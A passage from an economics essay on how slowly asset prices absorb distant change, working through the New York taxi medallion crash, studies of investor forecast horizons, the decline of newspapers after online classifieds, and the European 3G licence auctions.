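That bankruptcy figure comes from Brian Rosenthal's 2019 New York Times investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize (Pulitzer Prizes, *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*, 2020). Rosenthal and his colleagues interviewed 450 people, built a database of every medallion sale since 1995, and read thousands of loan documents and other records. They concluded that lenders, brokers and fleet owners had driven prices far above what medallions were worth.

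Medallion lenders once asked for large down payments and full repayment within five to ten years. From the early 2000s they competed by relaxing those terms, and by 2013 many buyers were putting down nothing. Some loans ran for as long as fifty years, and others required only interest payments, so the debt never shrank. Lenders also encouraged owners to borrow more whenever medallion prices rose, and owners spent the money on houses, college fees or more medallions.

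Looser loan terms can raise medallion prices even if nobody changes their forecast of taxi income. Near the peak, buyers typically paid about $4,500 a month on their loans. At 5 per cent interest, that payment repays a debt of about $424,000 over ten years, or covers the interest alone on a debt of $1,080,000. A driver who considered only whether they could afford the monthly payment could therefore bid about two and a half times as much under the new interest-only terms as under the old ones.

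Each sale at a higher price justified larger loans on every other medallion. Fleet owners had a reason to bid prices up. One of the largest said in a 2012 speech that he had deliberately overpaid at city auctions because the new price would raise the value of the medallions he already owned.

These loans delayed the fall in medallion prices by letting owners whose fares didn't cover their payments borrow the difference. They also made the fall steeper, because owners could no longer refinance once prices stopped rising, and lenders then called in loans and seized medallions.

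Some officials saw the danger before Uber was a serious rival. In 2010 Gary Roth, an analyst at the Taxi and Limousine Commission, warned that drivers were taking on loans they could not afford and that the market could collapse. Federal credit-union examiners wrote a paper on the risks in late 2011. Neither warning led to action. The commission's chairman from 2010 told Rosenthal he never saw Roth's report. He had wondered about the prices but thought medallions might have been too cheap for decades. That view was reasonable, given Van Doren and Sansing's calculation that medallions sold in 1994 for less than half their present value.

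### Uber or a credit bubble

The main evidence for a bubble is that the price of a medallion rose from $200,000 to more than $1 million between 2002 and 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Rosenthal reports that nearly all of the hundreds of industry veterans interviewed, including many lenders, thought the market would have collapsed even without Uber. However, they were interviewed after the collapse, when it is easy to believe it was inevitable.

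Others blame Uber. Matthew Daus, who ran the taxi commission during many of the auctions and later worked as a lawyer for lenders, called the crisis "primarily the result of Uber's exponential growth" (Windels Marx, *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report!*, 2020). A Montana State University thesis, *An economic analysis of the effect of Uber on taxi medallion values* (2017), estimates that Uber caused a loss of $9.6 billion in New York, or about $700,000 per medallion. That leaves little of the loss to attribute to a bubble. The Task Force did not decide whether medallions had been overvalued.

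It is hard to tell whether medallion prices at the peak were a bubble, because the answer depends on how much buyers expected their income to grow. A typical buyer at the peak earned about $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, and part of that was pay for driving. For a rough calculation, suppose the same person could have earned $30,000 a year in someone else's cab, which is about what Mohammed Hoque, one of the drivers in the investigation, made in 2014. The other $30,000 was then income from owning the medallion. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that income is worth $600,000 if it stays flat, but $1,000,000 if it grows by 2 per cent a year. The peak price could therefore have been reasonable for a buyer who expected modest growth, but it was $400,000 too high for one who expected none.

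Rosenthal points out that revenue per cab fell by only about 10 per cent after Uber came, while medallions eventually lost 90 per cent of their value. This is weaker evidence against Uber as the cause than it seems, because a medallion owner keeps only what is left after paying for the driver, the car and the fuel. New York taxis were collecting roughly $150,000 a year per medallion. If other costs stay the same, losing a tenth of that, or $15,000, halves a licence rent of $30,000. The revenue figure may also leave out medallions that stood idle, since daily trips in medallion taxis fell by 39 per cent between 2014 and early 2018.

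With the rent at $15,000 and no growth, a medallion is worth $300,000. If the sensible forecast in 2014 was flat income, the fall from $1,000,000 to about $200,000 consists of $400,000 of earlier overpayment, $300,000 of income lost to Uber, and $100,000 for everything else, including the fear of further losses and the lack of loans. If the sensible forecast was 2 per cent growth, buyers had not overpaid, and Uber caused most of the fall.

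The flat forecast fits the record of drivers' incomes better, so lending probably explains a large part of the peak. Toronto's lease payments are good evidence that Uber would have cut medallion prices severely even without a bubble. A burst bubble also helps explain why medallions fell further in Chicago than in New York, which puzzled Bagchi because Chicago's taxi revenue had fallen less. Bagchi suggests that street hailing and stricter rules for drivers protected New York. Rosenthal found that New York investors had also inflated Chicago's prices. At a 2006 auction, one group paid about $80,000 per medallion when the median private sale was at $51,000, then borrowed against the higher value of the hundreds it already owned. Chicago medallions rose about sevenfold from 2006 to the peak, so more of their peak price was overpayment.

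### Medallion Financial

Sceptics who owned no medallions could still bet indirectly on a fall in medallion prices by shorting the shares of Medallion Financial, a large lender to medallion buyers that had listed on the stock market in 1996. They could borrow the shares, sell them, and buy them back for less if the share price fell.

By June 2014 a record number of investors were short selling the company's shares. IHS Markit's *The Uber effect* (2014) reported that short positions exceeded 5 per cent of the shares and that the share price had fallen 16 per cent since January. New York medallions were still close to their record price. The shares fell at least several months before medallion prices dropped sharply at the end of that year. This is some evidence that investors already doubted the value of medallions but had no way to act on those doubts in the medallion market.

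The fall in the lender's share price doesn't prove that shareholders foresaw the fall in medallion prices. Its average medallion loan was only 36 per cent of the medallion's value, so prices could fall by more than half before most loans were in danger. More than 40 per cent of its investments were in other kinds of lending. Haggerty (2017) found that the shares and medallion sales declined together, but warned that the share price also depended on the company's borrowing costs and on general confidence in the market. IHS Markit identified the main risk, that medallions might return to their 2008 price of $550,000. The median price of an independent medallion fell to exactly that in the first quarter of 2016.

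The shares later fell to about $3, and after 2014 they are a poor guide to medallion prices. In December 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the company and its president with illegal schemes to push the share price back up, partly by countering what short sellers and bloggers were writing. According to NYU Law, the case was first resolved in May 2025.

Some lenders seem to have had doubts before the short sellers did. Medallion Financial had been reducing its medallion loans for years by late 2012, when its president praised medallions on television as "little cash cows". By then, other institutions were buying most of the loans made by one of the specialist credit unions. The credit union's former head called these sales standard banking practice, and spreading risk is sensible for any lender. But drivers deciding whether to pay $1 million for a medallion could not easily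 see that their lenders were cutting their own exposure.

### Prices and debt relief up to 2022

New York medallions sold for an average of $188,796 in January 2018 and for around $200,000 through most of 2019. Two-thirds of the transfers in 2019 were foreclosures, so those prices came largely from forced sales to buyers who could rarely get a loan. They may have been too low, just as 2014 prices were probably too high. *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022) puts the price after the crash at around $150,000. Haggerty argued in 2017 that driverless cars would affect future medallion prices more than Uber would.

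By 2019 more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy. One owner, Hoque, had bought his medallion for $1 million in 2014. He had heard of Uber by then, but nobody around him seemed worried. By the start of 2019 he had paid about $400,000 towards the medallion and still owed $915,000. Owners who had sold before the fall kept their gains, as Tullock's account of protected trades would predict.

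In January 2020, the Task Force proposed that the city and private investors buy medallion loans and reduce the amounts owed. That November, the city's comptroller backed a plan from the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, for lenders to write down the loans and the city to guarantee them (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal*). A year later, the city and the largest lender agreed on a version of this plan, under which the lender would cut eligible loans to $170,000 and the city would guarantee them.

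## Why news of distant change reaches share prices slowly

Taxi medallion prices can lag because few medallions change hands in any month. Shares in a large company trade every second, and sceptics can bet against them without owning any. If share prices still respond late to a distant change, there must be another cause. Investors may not look far enough ahead, or they may misjudge how fast a new product will spread. Those who do see the change coming may be unable to afford an early bet on it.

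### Looking only a few years ahead

Births are a good test of how far ahead investors look, because they change future demand predictably. A large cohort of babies, for example, will need school buses in about six years. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, studied when share prices respond to such changes.

They first projected the number of Americans of each age, using only the population, birth and death figures available at the time. These projections account for 84 per cent of the variation in how fast each age group grew over the next five years, and 70 per cent over the five years after that. They then used household surveys to estimate how spending on 48 kinds of goods varies with age. For example, spending on beer and wine peaks about twenty years earlier in life than spending on spirits. They combined the population projections with these spending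 patterns to forecast demand for each industry's products.

The forecasts mattered for profits. When demand grew by an extra percentage point a year, an industry's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) typically rose from 11.1 to 13.8 per cent.

DellaVigna and Pollet found that, from 1974 to 2003, an extra percentage point of yearly demand growth forecast for five to ten years ahead went with a return about 9 percentage points higher over the following year, after they adjusted for the movement of the whole market. Most other versions of the calculation gave between 5 and 10 points. If investors had looked that far ahead, share prices would have risen soon after the births, and later returns would have been normal. The effect was strongest for demand seven years away. Demand growth forecast for the next five years had no reliable effect, presumably because prices already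 included it.

This pattern suggests that investors begin to notice a change when it is roughly five years off. Analysts' published profit forecasts also extend only about five years ahead. In 1990, fewer than one in ten companies had a forecast that went that far.

Such a short horizon can badly distort a price. The licence from the earlier table, which earns $50,000 a year and will stop earning in exactly ten years, is worth $393,000. Buyers who look five years ahead, and assume that all later years will be like the fifth, would keep paying $1,000,000 for another five years. The price would then drop to $221,000 as the end of the income came within their horizon. It would lag public information by five years but still fall five years before the income did.

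The evidence for this horizon is only suggestive. An extra point of demand growth is a large difference, nearly twice the standard deviation of the forecasts. Birth rates also change slowly, so thirty years of data contain only a few separate swings. When DellaVigna and Pollet controlled for anything that affected all industries in a given year, the estimate fell to 6.9 points and was only marginally significant. A portfolio that bought the industries with the best long-range demand and sold short those with the worst earned about 6 per cent a year more than its risk seemed to justify. Over the longer period from 1939, the excess return was 4 per cent, which could be due to chance.

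### Misreading early adoption

Even investors who look ten years ahead can misjudge how quickly a new product will spread. Suppose that 1 per cent of a market uses the product, and that the odds of use, meaning users divided by non-users, double every year. Adoption reaches 2 per cent after one year, 7.5 per cent after three, and 50 per cent after about 6.6. Plotted over time, adoption forms an S-curve, which starts slowly, is steepest at the halfway point and then flattens. An investor who extends the first year's growth in a straight line expects about 4 per cent after three years and between 7 and 8 per cent after 6.6.

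The difference greatly affects what a threatened asset is worth. For example, an established company that would earn $100 million a year if it kept the whole market would be worth $1,250 million with no rival, at a discount rate of 8 per cent. Suppose its income falls in proportion as customers leave. One year after the new product reaches 1 per cent of the market, the company would be worth about $1,070 million on the straight line but only about $440 million on the S-curve.

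But a price of $1,070 million would not prove that investors had assumed straight-line growth, because many new products stall. An investor who understood S-curves, but gave this product a one-in-five chance of following one and otherwise expected it to stay at 2 per cent, would also pay about that price. Both forecasts fit the first year's adoption figures, so those figures cannot show which forecast investors used.

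Ma's study of ageing technology gives better evidence that investors misjudge decline, although it does not test the S-curve. The study covers US public companies from 1986 to 2016. Its citation counts exclude each company's own patents and citations, so that poor management or a shortage of cash is less likely to be mistaken for ageing technology. In one check, Ma compared patents for 5.25-inch hard disks with similar patents for the 3.5-inch disks that were replacing them. From the end of the 1980s, the patents for the larger disks became obsolete much faster.

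Companies with ageing technology went on to grow more slowly than others in the same industry. When a company's technology had aged one standard deviation faster, its profits grew by 2.9 percentage points less over the next five years, its output by 3.1 points less and its workforce by 1.8 points less. These differences are well under 1 percentage point a year, so they are easy to miss in any one year's accounts. New inventions affected growth faster, and their effect was often one and a half to three times as large.

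The shares did worse than the accounts might suggest. The gap in returns between the slowest-ageing and fastest-ageing companies, about 7 per cent a year, is near the top of Ma's estimates, which range from 4.4 to 7.3 per cent depending on how Ma adjusts for risk. Without adjustment, the gap is 3.7 per cent. Ma sorted the companies every June using only information that was already public, and each of these two groups held 30 per cent of them.

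A five-year horizon can't explain this result, because Ma found that analysts were too optimistic about the ageing companies' profits just one and two years ahead, well within the period they normally forecast. They seem to have missed the decline, even when its effects were close, because it was gradual and hard to see.

### The cost of betting early

An investor who foresees the decline must be able to keep a bet against the shares open until other investors agree. Suppose a fund manager believes that a share selling for $50 will be worth $10 in five years. The manager borrows 1,000 shares, sells them for $50,000, and leaves the proceeds with a broker, along with $50,000 of the fund's own money. Borrowing the shares costs $2,000 a year. The broker requires the account to hold at least 30 per cent more than it would cost to buy the shares back.

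In the second year, somebody makes a takeover bid for a similar company, and the share price jumps to $80. After two years of fees the account holds $96,000, while the shares would cost $80,000 to buy back. The cushion has shrunk to $16,000, or 20 per cent, so the broker makes a margin call, demanding another $8,000. If the fund cannot pay, the broker buys back the shares and returns the remaining $16,000, leaving the fund with a loss of more than two-thirds of its stake.

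In the fifth year the share falls to $10, as the manager predicted. If the fund had been able to keep its position, it would have made $30,000 after fees, a 60 per cent return. A more cautious manager could have put up $100,000 for the same bet and met the broker's requirement throughout, but the return would have been only 30 per cent over five years. Managers who are this cautious make smaller bets, which do little to correct the price.

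Clients, like brokers, can force an investor to close a bet. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, studied specialists who trade against wrong prices with other people's money. The clients do not understand the trades well, so they judge the specialists by recent results. When a price moves further from its true value, the specialists lose money and some clients withdraw their money, just as the opportunity improves.

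Their model illustrates the effect with an asset that specialists know is worth $1. Pessimism among other investors would push its price down to 70 cents, but the specialists' purchases hold it at 90. When the pessimism deepens, the specialists lose money, clients withdraw some of what is left, and the price drops to 76 cents. A buyer could now expect a return of 31 per cent, up from 11 per cent at 90 cents. The specialists know this but still have to sell some of their holding. The same can happen to specialists betting against an expensive share.

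Shleifer and Vishny argue that this problem is worse for shares than for bonds, because a bond's payments are nearly certain while the value of a share may stay in dispute for years. In their example, investors who specialised in cheap shares bought American bank shares as prices fell in 1990 and 1991, lost most of their clients' money as prices fell further, and had to sell. The shares then did very well, but many of those funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

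This explanation has limits. Investors with their own money or patient clients can step in when others are forced out. DellaVigna and Pollet also doubt that short-term pressure on managers accounts for their findings, since the strategy based on births earned good returns even when judged year by year. High costs of betting explain how a wrong price can last, but not why it became wrong.

### Newspapers and online classified advertising

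American newspapers faced a threat of this kind from around 2000. Classified advertisements brought them $19.6 billion in 2000, or 40 per cent of their advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *2000-2010*. Craigslist, a website with mostly free classified advertisements, started in 1995 and went national in 2000, the Columbia Journalism Review reports.

Some people in the business saw the danger early. In the advertising slump that followed, the recruitment site Onrec published an estimate that the internet had caused about 20 per cent of the downturn. A newspaper analyst at Deutsche Bank predicted that the next peak in job advertising would be lower than the last.

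Total advertising revenue seemed more reassuring. Pew Research Center's *Estimated advertising and circulation revenue of the newspaper industry* shows it falling from $48.7 billion in 2000 to $44.1 billion in 2002, then recovering to a record $49.4 billion in 2005. But the record was less than 2 per cent above the 2000 figure, so after inflation newspapers were earning less from advertising than in 2000.

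Craigslist still looked small. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, which Robert Seamans of New York University co-wrote, estimates that Craigslist saved advertisers $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, a little over 1 per cent of what newspapers earned from advertising in those years.

Buyers still paid large sums for newspapers. Lee Enterprises bought the publisher Pulitzer for about $1.5 billion in 2005. On 13 March 2006 McClatchy, the eighth-largest chain, agreed to buy Knight Ridder, the second-largest, for $6.5 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Knight-Ridder in $6.5 Billion Acquisition by The McClatchy Company* (2006) gives the terms as $40 in cash and about half a McClatchy share for each Knight Ridder share. In 2007 News Corp paid about $5 billion for Dow Jones, and the investor Sam Zell led an $8.2 billion buyout of Tribune. Tribune filed for bankruptcy within a year of the deal's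 completion.

McClatchy's shareholders doubted the purchase from the start. The shares fell from $66.29 in November 2005, when rumours of the deal began, to $40.39 the day after it closed in June 2006, according to SN&R's *Risky business*. The company's chairman, Gary Pruitt, maintained that newspapers were "still among the best media businesses", CJR reported. By February 2008 McClatchy had written off about $2.7 billion, and CBS News put the share price at $9.84, 85 per cent below its November 2005 level.

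The rest of the industry followed. Newspaper advertising revenue dropped to $37.8 billion in 2008 and $27.6 billion in 2009. Of the 14 publishers tracked in Newsosaur's *Newspaper share value fell $64B in ’08* (2008), a post on a blog about the newspaper business, the shares of eight fell by at least 90 per cent in 2008, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 38.5 per cent.

McClatchy's shares therefore lagged the adoption of online classifieds by about five years, but they started falling before the industry's total advertising sales, which turned down in the second quarter of 2006 (Newsosaur, 2008).

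Even in 2007, investors who assumed classified revenue would keep falling at its past rate would have badly underestimated the decline. Revenue had fallen by $5.4 billion in seven years, or about $770 million a year. At that pace it would have been around $12.7 billion in 2009, but it was roughly $6 billion, according to Poynter (2010). The recession caused part of the difference, since job advertising fell by nearly two-thirds between 2008 and 2009.

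Betting against newspapers early would have been uncomfortable, because anyone who sold their shares short in 2002 had to wait through three years in which advertising revenue grew by 12 per cent. Clients also put pressure on investors who bet on newspapers. The fund manager Bruce Sherman, whose firm held large stakes in newspaper companies, had forced the sale of Knight Ridder. Newswatch's *What-Ifs of a media eclipse* (2006) reports that by August 2006 his newspaper holdings were worth about 16 per cent less than before he forced the sale, and that he acknowledged in a letter that they were worrying some clients.

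### Slow pricing or real doubt

Investors may have reacted slowly because the threat was uncertain. In 2006 newspapers' own online advertising was growing at double-digit rates, so they might have kept the classified business by moving it to their websites. Even the US government thought local newspapers still had market power. In June 2006 it made McClatchy sell the St. Paul Pioneer Press to preserve competition for advertisers and readers in Minneapolis and St Paul (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Requires Divestiture in the Acquisition of Knight Ridder Inc*, 2006).

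The size of the later fall also does not show how wrong the earlier prices were, because buyers in 2005 could not have been expected to foresee the recession of 2008, and because debt magnified the losses. If a company is worth $5 billion and owes $3 billion, a 30 per cent fall in its value wipes out 75 per cent of the value of its shares.

The lowest prices may have been reasonable too. Newsosaur's *News-stock surge* (2010) reports that Lee's shares fell to 24 cents in 2009 and ended the year at $3.47, while two other publishers' shares became worthless. Prices would behave in much the same way if investors had correctly judged that each company's survival was uncertain.

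The newspaper case therefore can't show that investors neglected public information. It is a single industry, and people remember it because it collapsed.

Genuine uncertainty can explain why one price turned out to be much too high, but it less easily explains low average returns across many companies and years. The objection is therefore weakest against Ma's finding, especially because analysts erred in the same direction.

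DellaVigna and Pollet's result is less secure, mainly because it rests on a small number of independent swings in the birth rate. Uncertainty about demand is a poor explanation for the delay, since there is little doubt about how many ten-year-olds there will be in seven years. They accept that some unmeasured risk might explain the returns, but that risk would have to be linked to demand five to ten years away and not to demand in the next five years, which is hard to explain.

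Both findings concern changes that few investors were watching. A company's patent citations and the effect of the birth rate on bicycle makers rarely make the news. The findings are therefore weaker evidence that investors would be slow to price a technology that is in the headlines every day.

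## The 3G licence auctions and payment ahead of demand

In 2000, European phone companies paid for 3G licences that were not yet producing any income, whereas people who bought newspaper businesses in 2005 paid for existing income that was about to shrink. A 3G licence gave its owner the exclusive right to run a new kind of mobile network on a particular band of radio frequencies. The new networks were meant to carry data much faster than the existing second-generation networks, which carried calls, text messages and a little email.

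*The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, lists the services the industry expected to sell: fast internet access, video calls, online banking and shopping, music, games and films on demand, and remote access to home or work computers. Recent growth encouraged optimism. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2001), by Binmore and Klemperer, the two economists who led the academic team advising on the British sale, reports that the number of British mobile subscribers rose from 10 million in 1998 to 35 million in 2000.

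### The British auction

The government offered five licences, which ran until the end of 2021 and required each owner to build a network covering 80 per cent of the population by 2007. Thirteen companies took part. Four already ran mobile networks in Britain, and only the nine newcomers could bid for the largest licence.

All five licences were on sale at once, and no company could win more than one. In each round, a company without a top bid had to raise the bid on one of the licences by at least a set minimum, use one of a few permitted pauses, or leave the auction. Everyone could see all the bids after each round. Companies could switch between licences, so competition for one pushed up the prices of the others. The auction ended when only five bidders remained.

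Bidding opened on 6 March 2000 at a total of about £500 million. The government's advisers had forecast £1 billion to £3 billion, and the highest outside forecast found by the National Audit Office was £6 billion. Nobody withdrew until round 94, when the cheapest licence passed £2 billion. Four more companies left soon after, but the cable company NTL, bidding with France Telecom, stayed in until a licence cost about £4 billion. The total after 150 rounds was £22.5 billion.

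That was about £560 for every mobile phone in use in Britain. To earn 10 per cent a year on this sum over twenty years, the winners needed a yearly profit of about £66 per phone after paying to build and run the new networks.

### Similar licences at very different prices

The table, based on figures from Klemperer and the National Audit Office, shows that companies paid different amounts per person for 3G licences in similar countries. This suggests that the British price was not simply a forecast of 3G income.

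| Country | Auction | Licences sold or offered | Bidders | Euros per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March–April 2000 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 6 | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
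| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 | 5 | 95 |

In an ascending auction, the price stops rising when the last losing bidder gives up. If there are no losing bidders, the winners pay only the seller's minimum price, however much they think the licences are worth. In Switzerland, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale, partly because the government allowed companies to join forces. The four remaining bidders then paid little more than the minimum for the four licences.

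Share prices suggest that investors valued the Swiss licences at far more than the companies paid for them. When the number of bidders fell to four, shares in the phone company Swisscom jumped. Klemperer cites an estimate that the jump was as large as if investors now expected the winners to save 570 euros per inhabitant, plus or minus 320 euros. Even the low end of that range is more than ten times the actual price.

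The Dutch sale had a similar weakness, because five established operators were competing for five licences. The only independent newcomer stopped bidding after a rival threatened to sue it for damages. The government had forecast almost 10 billion euros and raised less than 3 billion.

German companies bid for twelve blocks of frequencies, and each winner needed two or three. After one of the seven bidders dropped out, the other six could have taken two blocks each and stopped. The bidding went on, apparently because the largest operators hoped to drive out a weaker rival, but nobody else left and the six companies ended up with two blocks each. *3rd generation (3G) mobile telecommunication services* (Mackley, 2009) cites a calculation that they paid about 20 billion euros more than they needed to. That was almost 40 per cent of the German total. Three months later Austria used the same design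 with six bidders, who settled for two blocks each almost immediately.

Expectations for 3G were also falling. Analysts' forecasts for the Swiss sale fell from as much as 1,000 euros per person after the British auction to 400 to 600 euros just before the Swiss auction. By 2001, typical forecasts for the remaining countries were about 50 euros. The Belgian and Greek prices therefore matched what companies then thought the licences were worth, but the Swiss price did not. Denmark invited sealed bids, which gave a newcomer a better chance of beating an established operator, and raised almost double what most analysts expected.

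Klemperer estimates that better-designed auctions would probably have raised more than 300 euros per person in every country that auctioned licences in 2000. He helped design the most successful sale, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Mackley calls such insiders' accounts "somewhat tendentious" and finds that several important influences on revenue were beyond the sellers' control. But it is hard to explain the Swiss result without citing the lack of rival bidders.

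A low auction price is therefore weak evidence of pessimism about a technology. A high price is more informative, because at least one losing bidder must have been prepared to pay nearly as much as the winners. In Britain, at least six companies thought a licence was worth around £4 billion.

### The winner's curse

Peter Bonfield, then chief executive of BT, later said that the industry had "spent £10 billion too much". Geoffrey Myers quotes the remark in an LSE Business Review post based on his book about spectrum auctions. One of the causes he suggests is the winner's curse, the tendency for the bidder who most overestimates the prize to win the auction.

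Suppose a licence will be worth £4 billion to any company that owns it. Five companies estimate its value at £2 billion, £3 billion, £4 billion, £5 billion and £6 billion. Their average is right, but if each makes a sealed bid equal to its own estimate, the winner pays £6 billion and loses £2 billion. In an ascending auction, the price stops at £5 billion and the winner loses £1 billion. A careful bidder avoids this by bidding less than its estimate, based on what the licence would probably be worth if every rival had estimated lower.

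The winner's curse should have been weaker in the British auction, where thirteen bidders competed for five licences. Suppose each licence is worth £4 billion to every bidder, the thirteen estimates of that value are spread evenly from £1 billion to £7 billion, and everyone stays in until the price reaches their own estimate. Five bidders remain when the price reaches £4.5 billion, so they overpay by an eighth. This model ignores the differences between licences and the advantages of established operators, but it suggests that the winner's curse alone could not have caused a very large loss, which would have required most of the bidders to be too optimistic.

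*Pot of gold or winner's curse?* (Cable, Henley and Holland, 2002) is an event study that compares share price moves around news of the British auction with moves at other times. It found no systematic evidence of a winner's curse. Some shares rose and others fell among both winners and losers, and the winners as a group suffered no lasting damage.

Mackley (2008) compared countries that awarded 3G licences in different ways. If auction winners had overpaid, companies that won licences without an auction should have gained by comparison. The study found evidence of such overpayment, known as the winner's curse, at least in the short term. A later thesis compared Germany's auction with Sweden's process, in which a committee chose the winners, and found that some auction winners had suffered the curse.

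The evidence therefore varies by country, and neither result settles whether the bidders were too optimistic, because event studies measure what shareholders thought of the purchase at the time. If shareholders overestimated 3G as much as the bidders did, the winners' shares would not have fallen.

### Fear of exclusion and easy money

Established operators also risked losing existing business if they didn't win a licence. Suppose an operator would be worth £10 billion with a 3G licence but only £5 billion without one, because customers would leave for rivals with better phones. It could sensibly bid up to £5 billion even if 3G added nothing to what customers spent. The bid would then reflect the value of the business it stood to lose, not the expected income from new services.

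Some bidders told the National Audit Office that they thought a British licence essential to their future, and many said they expected only a few companies to survive across Europe. But Binmore and Klemperer argue that the price was set by newcomers, which had no British mobile business to protect. This is a strong objection to the claim that the auction forced operators to overpay. It doesn't show that the price reflected a forecast of new spending, though, because a newcomer could also hope to take the profits that established operators were already making from ordinary calls.

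Companies also found it easy to raise money in the spring of 2000. Several entered the auction with up to about £2 billion in funding per licence, and bidders had time to ask for more during the seven weeks it lasted. Telecoms shares were at a record high amid a wider boom in technology shares. Legal disputes had delayed the sale until this peak, and the National Audit Office thinks the delay probably added billions of pounds to the proceeds.

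The later fall in prices fits this explanation. An index of European telecoms shares lost more than a third of its value between the British and Swiss auctions, and by the Danish auction it was below a third of its level during the British one. In November 2000 the same British agency offered 42 licences for fixed wireless broadband. It sold 16 of them, for a total of £38 million, although that service had always seemed less valuable than 3G.

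The timing alone can't show whether cheap capital or high hopes for 3G drove the bidding, because bad news about the technology and customers' interest in it arrived in the same months that shares fell. Technology shares also dropped sharply during the British auction, with little apparent effect on the bidding.

A fairly small change in expectations could have greatly changed what the licences were worth. A licence's value is the expected income minus the cost of the network, and analysts expected the networks to cost far more than the licences. If the present value of the income is £14 billion and that of the costs is £10 billion, the licence is worth £4 billion. A fall of a quarter in expected income, to £10.5 billion, would cut the licence's value to £500 million. The 90 per cent fall in forecasts between 2000 and 2001 could therefore have happened without anyone concluding that 3G would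 fail.

### The cost of delay

Most of the British winners planned to start selling 3G services in 2002, but in October 2001 suitable handsets and base stations were still in development. According to Mackley, the newcomer, Hutchison's Three, opened its network in March 2003, followed by Vodafone and Orange in 2004, and O2 (formerly BT's mobile business) and T-Mobile in 2005. O2 still missed its coverage target at the end of 2007.

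Some winners elsewhere never opened a network. In Germany, one of the six winners ceased operations in 2002 and another returned its licence in 2003, though each had paid more than 8 billion euros. Italy revoked one of its licences in 2006. The Finnish company Sonera had spent about 4 billion euros on licences in several countries, but by August 2001 most analysts valued them at nothing, according to a Financial Times report that Klemperer quotes. Sonera later wrote down much of their value.

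Mobile data became a mass-market product only after modern smartphones appeared. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007 and the first 3G model in July 2008, more than eight years after the British auction. People then began to use their phones for almost everything the industry had listed in 2000. The bidders had been right about what the technology could do, but they had expected demand much sooner.

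At a discount rate of 10 per cent, even a five-year delay removes about 38 per cent of the present value of the income, since £100 due five years late is worth £62 today. The loss is larger if the licence also has a fixed end date. A twenty-year licence with a flat income loses about 45 per cent of its value if it earns nothing in its first five years. The British winners would then have needed a yearly profit of about £119 per phone in the remaining fifteen years, instead of £66 in all twenty.

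A delay can do even more damage if the licence owner must still build the network on time. In the earlier example, a five-year delay reduces the value of the income from £14 billion to £8.7 billion. If the costs stay at £10 billion, the licence is worth less than nothing. Coverage obligations, which several regulators later relaxed, therefore made the licences riskier. Established operators had some protection because their second-generation networks kept earning money in the meantime.

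When the government's advisers first promoted the 3G auction, many companies questioned whether people wanted mobile data and could not see what they would use it for. Even so, nobody in 2000 could have known how long customers would take to adopt 3G.

### Whether the fees slowed investment

Many commentators blamed the networks' delay on the licence fees, which they said had left companies too little money to build. Binmore and Klemperer argue that a payment already made should not affect later decisions. If the government refunded the fees in 2010, with interest, they reason, phone companies would still charge whatever prices earned them the most, so the refund would only enrich shareholders. The same reasoning applies to investment. A consortium led by the Spanish company Telefónica spent over $7 billion on a German licence, while Telefónica's Spanish licence cost almost nothing, but the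 difference gave Telefónica no reason to invest less in Germany.

The two economists also defend the price. They compare the bidders to companies that develop a new drug or aircraft knowing they may lose heavily. In July 2000 Hutchison sold part of its stake in the newcomer's licence at a price that valued the whole licence at about £6 billion, compared with the £4.4 billion it had cost. The sale shows that other companies shared the winners' optimism, but not that it was justified.

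The argument about past payments is weaker for a company that had to borrow the money. BT owed £27.9 billion by March 2001, a third of it for 3G licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Mackley argues that heavy debts made further borrowing more expensive, which gave companies a reason to postpone building their networks. Binmore and Klemperer accept that this is possible, but doubt that it led companies to give up many highly profitable investments.

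The British evidence mostly supports them. The National Audit Office found no strong evidence that the fees would harm the wider economy. Four of the five winners had already arranged funding for their networks, and two said the high price gave them a reason to launch sooner. All five eventually opened networks in Britain, where the price per person was highest.

Cheap licences did not guarantee quick launches either. Finland and Sweden charged nothing up front, but Finland revoked one of its four licences in 2005 because the owner had not built enough of its network, and Orange abandoned Sweden after the regulator refused it a three-year extension. These cases suggest that high fees were not the main cause of delay. Fees may still have had an effect across Europe, because many of the same companies operated in several countries and debts from the British and German auctions could have reduced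 their spending in Sweden or Finland.

More recent evidence points the other way. *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (Marsden and Soria, 2017) compared countries that sold frequencies between 2008 and 2016. Where frequencies had cost more, fourth-generation (4G) services tended to be worse and less widely used, and customers paid more for data, even after allowing for differences in economic development. Marsden and Soria wrote the report for the GSMA, an association of mobile operators, which would benefit from lower fees. Governments that charge a lot may also run their telecoms markets badly in other ways. India, one of the report's examples, both overpriced frequencies and released them late.

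The fees probably added to some companies' difficulties, then, but late handsets and weak demand seem to have mattered more.

### Who kept the gains

The companies that won Britain's second-generation licences had paid only about £40,000 for them, so their shareholders kept most of the licence rent when mobile phones became popular. By auctioning the 3G licences, the government collected the expected rent before anyone had earned it, and the companies took the risk that it would never appear. The government used the money to pay down the national debt.

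The government also reduced the rent by licensing a fifth operator. It could have earned more by selling fewer licences, but it wanted competition to bring down prices. It is hard to tell from the 2000 price alone whether bidders allowed enough for this, so it helps to look at what operators paid once people were using mobile data every day.

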